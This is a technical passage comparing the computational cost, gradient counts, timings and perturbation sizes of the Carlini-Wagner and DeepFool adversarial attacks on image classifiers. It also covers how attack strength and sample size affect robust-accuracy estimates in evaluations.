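A score of zero is strictly a tie, but a real optimiser produces points scattered around the boundary, some of them on the far side.

Six of the nine runs fail, and a failed run can use as many steps as a successful one. Carlini's code starts the search at 0.001 instead of 0.01, which would add a failure at the beginning and drop the last success, so seven of the nine runs would fail. At 10,000 steps per run, the search would take 90,000 gradient evaluations. DeepFool needed one, but its answer was 0.971 from the starting point, and the true minimum distance is 0.784.

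### What the later runs can add

All three successful runs in the table end at the same point, which is the true minimum. Once c exceeds the threshold, its exact value does not change the location of this objective's minimum. If the optimiser were perfect, the attack could stop after the third run.

The choice of c matters in practice because real optimisers take a limited number of steps of limited accuracy. If plain gradient descent runs on the same example with a learning rate of 0.01 and c = 100, the penalty's gradient is so large that the first step lands at (1.0, 0.3), which is 1.02 from the start and 30 per cent further than necessary. The distance term then pulls the point back slowly until it recrosses the boundary and the penalty pushes it out again. With c = 1, the point first crosses the boundary after 304 steps, at a distance of 0.787, less than half a per cent above the minimum.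 A smaller c gives the distance term more influence on the way to the boundary, so the point crosses it closer to the start.

Values of c just above the threshold take the most steps to succeed. With c = 0.873, the same procedure needs 1,128 steps to cross the decision boundary. If the limit were 1,000 steps, the search would count this value as a failure and try a larger one. A binary search spends most of its later runs near the threshold, where these slow successes occur.

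On a neural network, runs with different values of c can also end in different local minima, so the smallest c that works is a good choice but not always the best. When Carlini and Wagner compared it with the best c they could find, the distance was within 5 per cent of the best in 70 per cent of cases and within 30 per cent in 98 per cent. The code therefore keeps the closest adversarial example from all the runs.

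### How the steps add up

When Carlini and Wagner compared the seven losses, they used 20 values of c and 10,000 steps for each, or 200,000 steps per input. Each step needs one forward and one backward pass. They report that Adam reached 95 per cent of the optimum within 1,000 steps in 92 per cent of cases, so most runs used nine-tenths of their computation on the last few per cent. They ran all 10,000 steps for completeness.

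Carlini's code reduces the number of values of c to nine, and later comparisons commonly use the same 9 × 10,000 setting. If the user asks for ten or more values, the last run repeats the smallest c that worked, or uses c = 10¹⁰ if none did.

The L2 code resets the image and Adam's running averages before each new value of c, and keeps only the bounds on c and the best example so far. Even if a run at c = 0.859 ends just short of the boundary, the next run has to start over.

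An early-abort option limits the waste. It checks the objective after every tenth of the maximum number of steps and ends the run if it has fallen by less than 0.01 per cent since the last check. With a limit of 10,000 steps, a run can stop after about 1,000 at the earliest, so nine runs take at least 9,000. The check uses the total objective over the whole batch, so one image that is still improving can keep all the others running.

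Two further choices can multiply the cost:

- **Random restarts.** Gradient descent can settle in a poor local minimum, so Carlini and Wagner describe running it again from several random points around the original image, no further away than the closest adversarial example so far. Five starting points would mean five times as many steps. Carlini's code does not include restarts.
- **Target classes.** A targeted search for the closest wrong class multiplies the cost by the number of classes tried. At 90,000 steps per search, this comes to 810,000 steps per image on CIFAR-10 and 9 million for 100 ImageNet classes.

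DeepFool needs about 30 gradient evaluations on CIFAR-10, so even a single 90,000-step search takes about 3,000 times as much computation. The Carlini-Wagner attack also takes almost the same number of steps for every image, because its settings determine that number, whereas DeepFool finishes sooner when the boundary is easy to reach. Rony (2019) concludes in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks* that the Carlini-Wagner attack needs too many iterations to be practical for training robust models. DeepFool had been fast enough for this on small networks.

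### The L0 and L-infinity versions

Gradient descent cannot minimise the number of changed pixels directly, because that number only changes in jumps. The L0 attack therefore runs the L2 attack repeatedly. After each success, it estimates how much each pixel's change contributed to fooling the classifier by multiplying the change by the gradient of the loss at that pixel. It then freezes the pixel that contributed least at its original value and runs the L2 attack again on the remaining pixels. When the L2 attack fails, the L0 attack returns the last successful solution.

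This puts a third loop around the other two. On a CIFAR-10 image, freezing one pixel at a time could take up to 1,024 rounds, each with its own search for c. Carlini (2016), in *l0_attack.py*, uses several shortcuts:

- It freezes several pixels per round, up to ten at first if every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image has changed.
- Each round starts from the previous round's solution instead of the original image. This is a warm start, and it helps because freezing a few more pixels usually changes the solution very little.
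- A run ends at the first success and has a limit of 1,000 steps.
- After a failure, the code doubles c and continues from the current point. It never lowers c again, so later rounds do not repeat the small values that have already failed.

The last round still takes many steps, because the attack stops only when c passes 2 million. If c was about 1 in the last successful round, the code tries 21 more values at 1,000 steps each before ruling out a smaller set of pixels. Carlini and Wagner say that warm starts made the L0 attack about as fast as the L2 attack from a single starting point on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but that it remained much slower on ImageNet.

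The L-infinity norm depends only on the largest change, so its gradient acts on only one coordinate. If one pixel has changed by 0.5 and another by 0.499, a step reduces the first while the second grows past it, and the next step reverses their roles. Gradient descent can keep alternating like this without making progress.

Carlini and Wagner replaced the norm with a penalty on every change above a threshold τ:

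c · ℓ(x + r) + Σᵢ max(rᵢ − τ, 0).

The threshold τ starts at 1. Whenever the attack succeeds with all changes below τ, it multiplies τ by 0.9 and runs again, stopping when it can no longer meet the limit. On Carlini and Wagner's CIFAR-10 network, the average L-infinity distance for a random target was 0.013, which takes about 41 reductions to reach. Each round also has to find a working value of c again, starting low and doubling it. Here too, warm starts cut the running time to about that of the L2 attack.

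### Default settings in software libraries

Software libraries use the same name for versions of the L2 attack that require very different amounts of computation. Foolbox keeps the original settings. *implementing Carlini-Wagner attack* (2018), a thread on the CleverHans developers' mailing list, lists that library's defaults at the time, which required 18 times less computation than the original settings. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.attacks.evasion* module allows only ten steps for each value of c.

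| Implementation | Values of c | Steps per value | Maximum steps | First c | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini's code | 9 | 10,000 | 90,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Foolbox | 9 | 10,000 | 90,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| CleverHans (2018) | 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| ARES | 4 | 200 | 800 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Torchattacks | 1 | 50 | 50 | 1 | 0.01 |

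The largest setting allows 1,800 times as many steps as the smallest. The step counts are not perfectly comparable, because the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox adds a line search that the original lacks. At each step, the search can halve or double the step length up to five times, which makes better use of each gradient but needs extra forward passes.

ARES uses a learning rate 20 times the original to compensate for its short runs. In comments in the L2 code, Carlini warns that setting the iteration limit too low requires a high learning rate and will produce poor results.

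The number of values tried also limits how large c can become. Under the original rule of multiplying by 10, nine values starting at 0.001 can reach 100,000, but four values starting at 0.01 can reach only 10. If an image needs a larger c than the search can reach, extra steps within each run are unlikely to help.

Torchattacks skips the binary search because it would take too much time, according to a note in the code, and keeps c at 1 unless the user changes it. That is enough in the worked example, where the threshold is 0.867. But if the classifier's score were half as large everywhere, every label would stay the same and the threshold would double to 1.73. The attack would then fail, even though the classifier is no harder to fool.

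The same code also converts the image to the variable u without first shrinking it towards grey. A pixel at exactly 0 or 1 therefore starts at an infinite u, where its gradient is zero, so the attack can never change it. In an MNIST image, these pixels include the black background, which is most of the picture.

The early-abort option also varies between implementations. In the L2 code it stops when progress stalls, but in the L0 code it stops at the first success. Foolbox enables its own version by default for the L2 attack, and this version is documented as stopping at the first adversarial example. Taken literally, that would end each run before the distance term could shorten the perturbation.

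Fixing c instead of searching for it can speed up the attack, according to Papernot, Faghri and colleagues' *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2018). They also ask researchers to publish the library version and every attack parameter with their results.

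## Time, gradient counts and perturbation size measured side by side

On the same network, Carlini-Wagner usually takes between ten and several thousand times as long as DeepFool, and its perturbations are usually smaller, often by about half. Both patterns have exceptions. On ImageNet, one version of DeepFool took two to three times as long as Carlini-Wagner. On one MNIST network, Carlini-Wagner computed 90,000 gradients per image but succeeded on only 5 per cent of the images, compared with 93 per cent for DeepFool.

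### The first comparison

Carlini and Wagner compared their attack with DeepFool when they introduced it in 2016. They describe their L2 and L-infinity attacks as typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, and report these average L2 distances:

| Data | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool | DeepFool / Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.36 | 2.11 | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.85 | 5.0 |
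| ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.91 | 2.8 |

Carlini and Wagner's distances took many more searches than DeepFool's. To compare their targeted attack with DeepFool, which is untargeted, they used their best case, the closest result among all the wrong classes they tried. This took nine searches per image on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 100 on ImageNet. Even a single search for a random class gave perturbations that averaged 1.76 on MNIST and 0.33 on CIFAR-10, shorter than DeepFool's.

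The best case also counts the distance as zero for any image the network already misclassifies. Carlini and Wagner's CIFAR-10 network classified only 80 per cent of images correctly, so zeros may make up a fifth of the values in that average. Excluding them would raise the average from 0.17 to about 0.21, still only a quarter of DeepFool's 0.85.

But the 0.85 figure looks too high. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues later measured a median distance of 0.15 for DeepFool on a CIFAR-10 network with the same architecture and training settings. Some of the difference may arise because each group trained its own network, and because a few images that need very long perturbations can raise a mean above the median. But a gap of more than fivefold suggests that the two groups' versions of DeepFool behaved differently. The fivefold advantage on CIFAR-10 is therefore the least reliable of the three.

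### Seconds per image, and a reversal on ImageNet

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, timed both attacks on one machine while testing a defence. The defence simplifies each image, for example by reducing its number of colours, and flags the image as adversarial if this changes the network's output too much. To test it, they ran several attacks on 100 images from each dataset, using a GeForce GTX 1080 graphics card. Their code for DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner came from the attacks' authors.

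They ran Carlini-Wagner with two choices of target: the next class in the dataset's numbering, and the class that the network considered least likely. The L2 results were:

| Data and attack | Seconds per image | Success rate | Average confidence | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DeepFool | 0.4 | 98% | 73% | 0.235 |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner, next class | 10.4 | 100% | 98% | 0.288 |
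| CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner, least likely class | 12.0 | 100% | 97% | 0.358 |
| ImageNet, DeepFool | 60.2 | 89% | 80% | 0.726 |
| ImageNet, Carlini-Wagner, next class | 20.6 | 90% | 76% | 0.666 |
| ImageNet, Carlini-Wagner, least likely class | 29.1 | 97% | 76% | 1.027 |

On CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner took 26 to 30 times as long as DeepFool and returned longer perturbations. It had to reach one particular class, and Xu and colleagues had tuned the attacks to produce wrong answers with high confidence, since low-confidence examples would have been easy to reject. For Carlini-Wagner, this means raising κ to push the image past the boundary. The longer perturbations therefore don't show that it searched badly.

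DeepFool's images went past the boundary too. On CIFAR-10, the classifier's wrong answers for these images had an average confidence of 73 per cent. Exactly on the boundary, the top two classes are tied, so neither can have a probability above 50 per cent. None of these distances is therefore a good estimate of the minimal perturbation.

The other Carlini-Wagner attacks were much slower. On CIFAR-10, the L-infinity attack took 225 seconds per image and the L0 attack took 367 to 426 seconds. On MNIST, the L-infinity attack took about 50 seconds per image, while the L2 attack took 0.3 to 0.4 seconds. Carlini and Wagner had said that warm starts made the L-infinity and L0 attacks about as fast as the L2 attack. Batching probably explains much of the difference, because the L2 code processes many images at once, which reduces the time per image.

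Xu and colleagues left DeepFool out of their MNIST results because people could not recognise the images it produced. They believe DeepFool's linear approximation did not hold for that network.

The order of the two L2 attacks reversed on ImageNet, where DeepFool was slower than Carlini-Wagner. DeepFool took 150 times as long as on CIFAR-10, while Carlini-Wagner took only two to two and a half times as long. DeepFool must have computed far more gradients on ImageNet, because each gradient took about the same time on both networks. The single-step fast gradient sign method took 0.02 seconds per image on both datasets, and a repeated version of it took 0.2 seconds on both.

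The 150-fold increase in DeepFool's running time from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet is probably due mainly to the number of classes. If the code computed a gradient for every class at each step, it needed 100 times as many gradients per step on ImageNet. Failed attacks could explain the remaining factor of 1.5, because they run until they reach the iteration limit, and DeepFool failed on 11 per cent of the ImageNet images but only 2 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images. If a successful attack takes three steps and a failed one takes 50, the average rises from 3.9 steps to 8.2. Failures alone would therefore roughly double the time, which is much less than the full increase.

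This explanation is an inference from the timings. *EvadeML-Zoo*, the code that accompanies the study, takes each attack's parameters from the command line, so the settings can vary between runs. But the original DeepFool paper supports the explanation by showing that DeepFool is not inherently slow on ImageNet. In that paper, the attack took 0.51 or 0.80 seconds per image on a weaker graphics card.

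The Carlini-Wagner times, by contrast, look short. At 0.02 seconds per gradient, 90,000 sequential steps would take half an hour, but the attack finished in 20.6 to 29.1 seconds per image. It either ran on a batch of images, used far fewer steps, or did both. The reversal therefore probably reflects a slow way of running DeepFool and a relatively fast way of running Carlini-Wagner.

### What 55 hours of searching found

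The last steps of a Carlini-Wagner search can add little, as a much longer run shows. In *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) compared several attacks with one of their own, which relies on a ReLU network being exactly linear within each of a huge number of small regions. Their attack samples regions near the best adversarial example found so far and solves for the closest one in each.

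They timed four attacks on 500 CIFAR-10 images, using a single graphics card and a network with eight convolutional layers:

| Attack | Total time | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | under 1 minute | under 0.12 seconds |
| PGD, 10,000 random starts, one value of ε | 18 hours | 130 seconds |
| Carlini-Wagner, up to 100,000 steps per value of c | 55 hours | 396 seconds |
| Croce and colleagues' attack | 150 hours | 1,080 seconds |

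Carlini-Wagner took at least 3,300 times as long as DeepFool. This version of the attack tried up to 40 values of c, and so could run up to 4 million steps per image, 44 times the usual maximum. Many searches probably stopped early. At the speed of the PGD run, which allowed 400,000 steps per image, 4 million steps would have taken 180 hours.

Robust accuracy on this network, which classified 89.2 per cent of the images correctly without an attack, was as follows:

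| ε | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner, 10,000 steps | Carlini-Wagner, 100,000 steps | Lowest from any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 72.2% | 69.4% | 69.4% | 67.6% |
| 0.15 | 62.6% | 55.4% | 55.2% | 53.6% |
| 0.20 | 51.2% | 43.4% | 43.2% | 42.2% |
| 0.30 | 33.8% | 21.6% | 21.6% | 21.6% |
| 0.40 | 20.8% | 9.4% | 9.2% | 9.2% |

DeepFool was the weakest attack at most distances. At ε = 0.3, it overstated robust accuracy by 12.2 percentage points, or 61 of the 500 images. It ran in less than a minute, but its estimate of the network's robust accuracy was closer to a third when the correct figure was closer to a fifth.

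Raising the limit from 10,000 to 100,000 steps, however, changed the result by at most 0.2 points on this network, and by at most 0.8 points on two other CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and colleagues had trained on adversarial examples. A limit of 10,000 steps was therefore enough to get most of the advantage over DeepFool. At the three smallest distances, PGD found adversarial examples for more images than even the 100,000-step version did.

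The size of DeepFool's error depends on the data. Croce and colleagues calculated how far the robust accuracy under each attack exceeded the lowest found by any attack, and averaged the difference across three networks and five values of ε. On CIFAR-10, the average excess was 8.1 points for DeepFool and 0.4 for the longer Carlini-Wagner attack. The corresponding figures were 6.4 and 1.7 on German traffic signs, and 31.4 and 16.8 on MNIST.

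The gap between the two attacks also depends on how the network was trained. Croce and colleagues tested four small CIFAR-10 networks trained to make their robustness easier to prove. On these, DeepFool's robust accuracy was at most 3.6 percentage points above Carlini-Wagner's, and in one case it was slightly lower, at 37.4 per cent against 37.6. Two of the four were trained with a method that enlarges the regions in which the network is linear, which should suit DeepFool's linear approximation.

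### Gradient counts

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues mainly counted gradients instead of seconds. They ran Carlini-Wagner with nominally up to 90,000 steps and recorded the average number of gradients per image and the median L2 distance:

| Network and data | DeepFool gradients | Carlini-Wagner gradients | Ratio | DeepFool distance | Carlini-Wagner distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 14 | 90,000 | 6,400 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
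| ViT-B-16, CIFAR-10 | 19 | 91,208 | 4,800 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 23 | 82,667 | 3,600 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, adversarially trained | 34 | 52,000 | 1,500 | 1.36 | 1.17 |

ViT-B-16 is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The other three networks are convolutional. Both attacks fooled every network on at least 98 per cent of the images, so the medians cover nearly the same images.

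The benefit of the extra gradients varied widely between networks. On WRN-28-10, Carlini-Wagner cut the median distance by more than half. On the adversarially trained ResNet-50, it used 1,500 times as many gradients as DeepFool for a perturbation only 14 per cent shorter. Adversarial training may help DeepFool by making the boundary flatter. The same researchers had measured an average curvature of 74 for a network with standard training, but only 4.3 and 1.7 for two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks.

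Max-pooling had the opposite effect, raising DeepFool's median distance from just over twice Carlini-Wagner's to about 3.6 times on both a ResNet-18 and a MobileNet.

Carlini-Wagner performed far worse than the best attacks on ImageNet, despite the amount of computation it used. On the standard ResNet-50, four newer attacks found median distances of 0.09 or 0.10 with at most 1,000 gradients each, less than half of Carlini-Wagner's 0.21. An evaluation that used only Carlini-Wagner would have made the network look more than twice as robust as it was.

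The length of DeepFool's perturbations on WRN-28-10 is uncertain. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues report 0.26 in this comparison but 0.19 in their line-search experiment, and do not explain the difference. With the lower figure, DeepFool's perturbations would be 1.6 times as long as Carlini-Wagner's instead of 2.2 times.

The paper also does not say how it counted the gradients for DeepFool's candidate classes. One gradient per step would mean 14 steps on WRN-28-10, but the paper says DeepFool typically takes fewer than four. The ImageNet total of 23 is too low to include a gradient for each of the 1,000 classes. The figures fit best with ten gradients per step, which would mean averages of 1.4 to 3.4 steps on the four networks.

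On that reading, the choice of ten candidates explains much of DeepFool's advantage on ImageNet. An average of 2.3 steps with all 1,000 classes would take about 2,300 gradients, and the ratio would fall from 3,600 to 36. DeepFool would then need more gradients than a Carlini-Wagner attack with the ARES default limit of 800 steps. The ImageNet reversal in Xu and colleagues' timings could therefore appear in gradient counts too.

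The Carlini-Wagner counts are easier to interpret because each step needs one gradient, so nine runs of 10,000 steps need at most 90,000. The averages below that probably come from runs that stopped early. The count of 91,208 on ViT-B-16 is over the limit. It may include some extra computation, or the settings may have been slightly different, but neither would noticeably change the ratio.

### When the longer search fails

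More computation does not guarantee a stronger attack. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also attacked an MNIST network trained with interval bound propagation (IBP). This method calculates how far each output could move if the input varied within a given range, and trains the network to keep the right answer over the whole range. The results were:

| Attack | Gradients per image | Fooling rate | Median L2 distance |
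|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 43 | 93.4% | 5.31 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 90,000 | 4.63% | None given |
| Best distance from any attack | 1,000 | 100% | 1.26 |

Carlini-Wagner used about 2,100 times as many gradients as DeepFool and fooled the network on a twentieth as many images. Carlini-Wagner found no adversarial example for more than half of the images, so a median distance over all of them would be meaningless. An evaluator who used only this attack would have measured robust accuracy above 90 per cent at any ε, provided the network was accurate before the attack.

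DeepFool's result was also poor, despite its high fooling rate. Its L2 distance of 5.31 is equivalent to switching about 28 pixels from black to white (5.31² ≈ 28), while the best attack needed the equivalent of fewer than two. At ε = 1.5, more than half of the images would have counted as robust under DeepFool, but fewer than half under the best attack. The fooling rate alone would not have shown this error, because it counts a success at any distance.

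The Carlini-Wagner attack failed only on the robust network. On an MNIST network with standard training, it fooled 99.8 per cent of images with a median distance of 1.35, almost equal to the best result of 1.34. It used 90,000 gradients in both cases.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues do not say why the attack failed. A small penalty constant c is unlikely to be the reason, since nine failures in a row would normally raise c to at least 100,000. The gradients may have given Carlini-Wagner's small steps no useful direction, and DeepFool's much longer steps may have carried it past the areas where Carlini-Wagner got stuck.

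Croce and colleagues found a similar weakness on another MNIST network, which had been adversarially trained against L-infinity changes. These were the robust accuracies at an L2 distance of 2:

| Attack | Robust accuracy at ε = 2 |
|---|---|
| DeepFool | 91.8% |
| Carlini-Wagner, 10,000 steps | 65.2% |
| Carlini-Wagner, 100,000 steps | 64.4% |
| PGD, 10,000 random starts | 53.6% |
| Croce and colleagues' attack | 3.2% |

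Raising the step limit tenfold lowered robust accuracy by less than one point, so an evaluator might have concluded that the attack had converged, even though the measured accuracy was still 61 points too high. Croce and colleagues note that gradient-based L2 attacks do especially badly on networks trained against L-infinity changes. IBP training usually targets L-infinity changes too, so the two failures may have the same cause.

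Croce and colleagues also left Carlini-Wagner out of their tests on two larger CIFAR-10 networks because its default settings gave no meaningful results. They did run DeepFool on these networks, but it was weak there too. On the network with standard training, robust accuracy at ε = 0.1 was 63 per cent under DeepFool and 43 per cent under PGD with 1,000 random starts.

### Why seconds are less reliable than gradient counts

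The ratio of two attacks' running times can be very different from the ratio of their gradient counts. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues timed Carlini-Wagner on WRN-28-10 at 734.8 seconds and SuperDeepFool, which uses DeepFool as its inner loop, at 0.48 seconds. They did not time DeepFool itself. Carlini-Wagner took about 1,500 times as long as SuperDeepFool but used 3,600 times as many gradients, so it averaged about 8 milliseconds per gradient, compared with 19 for SuperDeepFool. SuperDeepFool's extra time per gradient may come from forward passes or from work outside the network.

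The same attack can also take very different times on two networks. On an adversarially trained network that the researchers also describe as a WRN-28-10, Carlini-Wagner took 5,402 seconds, more than seven times as long as on the first. It averaged 90,000 gradients on the first network, the maximum for its usual settings, so extra steps are unlikely to explain the difference. The time per gradient must have risen, perhaps because the networks' code differed or the hardware was busier. Someone who saw only the running times might conclude that the attack needs more steps on robust networks.

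Four things commonly distort timings of these two attacks:

- **Batching.** An attack that handles 100 images together can look many times faster than one that handles them singly, even if both compute the same number of gradients for each image.
- **Library code.** Two versions of an attack can compute different numbers of gradients for the same step, as the two versions of DeepFool in AttackBench did. Timings also include data transfers and other overhead, which take up a larger share of a short attack.
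- **Number of classes.** A ratio measured on CIFAR-10 may not apply to ImageNet, because extra candidate classes slow down only DeepFool.
- **Early stopping.** A few failures can dominate DeepFool's average time. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* allowed it up to 100 iterations. If 95 per cent of images take three steps and the rest take 100, the average is 7.9 steps, of which the failures account for nearly two-thirds.

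Gradient counts, unlike running times, don't depend on batching or hardware. They still depend on the code, the number of classes and the stopping rule, but these effects are easier to see in a count than in a time. A count of 3,000 for DeepFool on ImageNet would suggest that the code computed gradients for every class, whereas a time of 60 seconds could have many explanations.

Gradient counts leave out forward passes, so a line search adds nothing to the total. A gradient through a small MNIST network also counts the same as one through a large ImageNet network, which is a problem when estimating how long an evaluation will take, though not when comparing attacks on the same network. A useful report would give the number of forward and backward passes, the number of candidate classes and the time per pass.

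The timings from Xu and colleagues (2017) and Croce and colleagues (2019) would be much shorter on today's hardware. Both attacks are still in use. In *Testing the limits* (2025), Zarras, Kollarou and colleagues ran them through the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox on five networks and compared the networks' accuracy and misclassification rates under attack. That library's Carlini-Wagner attack takes at most 100 steps by default, so its running time with those settings would be a poor estimate of the 90,000-step version's.

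Gradient counts are easier to apply to new hardware than running times, because an evaluator only needs to measure the time per gradient for the network. If a gradient takes 0.1 milliseconds per image in a large batch, Carlini-Wagner's 90,000 gradients take 9 seconds per image, and DeepFool's 14 take 1.4 milliseconds if it can use batches of the same size.

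## How attack time limits the number of samples tested

An evaluator who doesn't have time to run a slow attack on a whole test set can test fewer images, run fewer steps on each image or switch to a faster attack. Testing fewer images makes the measured robust accuracy less precise, while running fewer steps or using a faster attack makes it too high. This overestimate is often larger than the sampling error from testing fewer images. Croce and colleagues found that DeepFool overstated robust accuracy by about 8 percentage points on average on the three CIFAR-10 networks in their main comparison, while the typical sampling error from testing only 100 random images is about 5 points.

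### From seconds per image to images per day

Carlini and Wagner wrote that none of their attacks took longer than a few minutes on any image. That is fast enough for an attacker, but at three minutes per image, an evaluator would need about 21 days to test all 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set.

The number of images that fit into a given amount of computing time is

images per network = GPU time available / (seconds per image × number of networks × number of runs per image).

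One day on one graphics card is 86,400 seconds. With one network, one run per image and the CIFAR-10 timings from the previous section, this gives:

| Attack | Seconds per image | Images per day | Time for 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool, Xu and colleagues | 0.4 | 216,000 | 67 minutes |
| Carlini-Wagner L2, Xu and colleagues | 10.4 | 8,300 | 29 hours |
| Carlini-Wagner L-infinity, Xu and colleagues | 225 | 384 | 26 days |
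| Carlini-Wagner L2, up to 100,000 steps per value of c, Croce and colleagues | 396 | 218 | 46 days |

Running the attack several times per image quickly reduces these numbers. Targeting all nine wrong classes, at 10.4 seconds each, leaves time for about 920 images a day instead of 8,300. On ImageNet, where a search took 20.6 seconds, trying 100 target classes per image leaves time for 42 images a day.

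A fixed-budget attack also has to be run separately for each distance ε. Croce and colleagues tested five distances, so PGD, at 18 hours per distance, took about 90 hours per network, while Carlini-Wagner took 55 hours for all five.

Each image is a separate search, so 46 graphics cards could finish the 46-day job in a day, though the total computing time would be the same. Faster hardware helps more because it reduces that total. At 9 seconds per search, as in the example at the end of the previous section, one card could attack the full CIFAR-10 test set in 25 hours, but comparing 20 networks would still take about three weeks.

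### Sample sizes in practice

Xu and colleagues used the first 100 correctly classified images from each dataset because some of their attacks were too slow to run on more. They gave every attack the same images, so the slowest attacks limited the sample size for all of them. Their timings for the 11 attacks on CIFAR-10 add up to about 36 hours for 100 images, and the L0 and L-infinity versions of Carlini-Wagner account for more than 96 per cent of that. DeepFool alone could have covered the full test set in just over an hour. The nine attacks they ran on ImageNet would have taken about three and a half years on all 50,000 validation images.

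The small sample also made their detection results less precise. They tested their detector on only half of the adversarial examples, so the detection rate for each attack is based on about 50 images. The detector caught 77 per cent of DeepFool's successful examples on CIFAR-10, but the 95 per cent margin of error is more than 11 percentage points either way.

Carlini and Wagner tested the first 1,000 images of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images. On ImageNet they saved time mainly by targeting a random 100 of the 999 wrong classes. Sampling images at random adds noise to the average distance without biasing it, but sampling classes makes the best-case distance too large, because the sample includes the closest wrong class for only about one image in ten. For about a third of images, it misses all ten of the closest classes. The average best-case distance of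 0.32 that they reported for ImageNet is therefore probably too high.

Croce and colleagues used the first 500 test images for most of their comparisons but only 100 for two larger CIFAR-10 networks. On those networks they also cut PGD from 10,000 random starts to 1,000, because 10,000 would have taken too much computation. The largest gap there between PGD and their own attack was 3 percentage points, which is three images.

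Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017) reduced the number of steps instead of the number of images. In *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, they ran Carlini-Wagner on all 10,000 MNIST test images with every wrong class as a target, which makes 90,000 searches per network. They limited most of these searches to 100 steps. With 90,000 steps per search, the same test would have needed 8.1 billion gradient evaluations per network instead of 9 million.

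### How precise a small sample is

If an evaluator tests n randomly chosen images and finds a robust accuracy of p, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

In about 95 per cent of samples, the result falls within 1.96 standard errors of the value that the same attack would give on an unlimited number of images. The last column below uses the slowest Carlini-Wagner timing from the earlier table:

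| Images | Margin at 50% robust accuracy | Margin at 10% or 90% | Carlini-Wagner time at 396 seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points | ±5.9 points | 11 hours |
| 500 | ±4.4 points | ±2.6 points | 55 hours |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | ±1.9 points | 4.6 days |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 points | ±0.6 points | 46 days |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many images. These margins apply when the result is used to estimate accuracy on new images of the same kind. If the evaluator only wants the accuracy on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, testing all of them leaves no sampling error, and testing 1,000 leaves a margin of 2.9 percentage points instead of 3.1.

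The formula applies to random samples, but evaluators often take images from the start of the test set. This is a problem when the images are not in random order, as in MNIST, whose creators describe the first 5,000 test images as cleaner and easier than the last 5,000. A test on the first 500 or 1,000 may therefore make a network look more robust than the full set would, and the margin of error does not account for this. Choosing the same number of images at random would avoid the problem without adding attack time.

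Testing only correctly classified images gives a higher robust accuracy than testing all images. The ImageNet network that Xu and colleagues attacked classified 68 per cent of images correctly. If half of those withstood an attack, robust accuracy would be 50 per cent on the correctly classified images but 34 per cent on all images. Dropping images whose searches exceed a time limit also biases the result, because DeepFool takes longest on the images for which the network is hardest to fool.

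### Comparing two networks on the same images

Comparing two networks takes fewer images if both are tested on the same ones. Suppose that, under attack, network A classifies 275 of 500 images correctly and network B classifies 250, a difference of 5 percentage points. If each network had its own random sample, the margin of error on the difference would be 6.2 points, so A's lead could easily be due to chance.

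With the same 500 images, the uncertainty comes only from the images on which the networks disagree. If A alone is right on 45 images and B alone on 20, the standard error of the difference is

√(45 + 20 − (45 − 20)² / 500) / 500 = 0.016.

The margin of error is then 3.1 points, so A's 5-point lead is clearly more than chance. Testing the networks on separate samples would take about 1,950 images per network to reach the same precision.

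Carlini and colleagues also recommend comparing attacks image by image, and counting an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. If two attacks each leave 50 per cent of images correctly classified, the combined figure could be anywhere from zero to 50 per cent, depending on how many of the same images both attacks cause the model to misclassify.

Using the same images does not correct for a weak attack. Croce and colleagues attacked two adversarially trained MNIST networks, one trained against changes limited in L2 and the other against changes limited in L-infinity. At an L2 distance of 2, they measured these robust accuracies on the same 500 images:

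| Attack | L2-trained network | L-infinity-trained network | More robust network |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 79.0% | 91.8% | L-infinity, by 12.8 points |
| Carlini-Wagner, 100,000 steps | 70.6% | 64.4% | L2, by 6.2 points |
| Lowest from any attack | 67.2% | 3.2% | L2, by 64.0 points |

DeepFool's results favoured the wrong network by a large amount. The margin of error on the difference would be only 4.3 points even if the two results had come from separate samples, so an evaluator would have had good statistical grounds for a false conclusion. Testing more images would have made that conclusion look even more certain.

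### Sampling error against attack error

Carlini and colleagues note that a few hundred or a few thousand random samples are often enough to estimate average-case robustness, but that random sampling does not work for the worst case. Robust accuracy is an average over images, so it can be estimated from a sample of them, but the result for each image depends on the worst perturbation within ε, which the attack has to find.

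The mean squared error combines the two sources of error. If the true robust accuracy is R and an attack inflates it by b on average, then a test on n images has

mean squared error = b² + (R + b)(1 − R − b) / n.

An attack that always finds the worst case has b = 0. With R = 0.5 and 100 images, its mean squared error is 0.25 / 100 = 0.0025, and the square root gives a typical error of 5 percentage points. For a weak attack on 10,000 images, the second term is at most 0.000025. The weak attack is therefore less accurate overall once

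b > √(0.0025 − 0.000025) ≈ 0.05,

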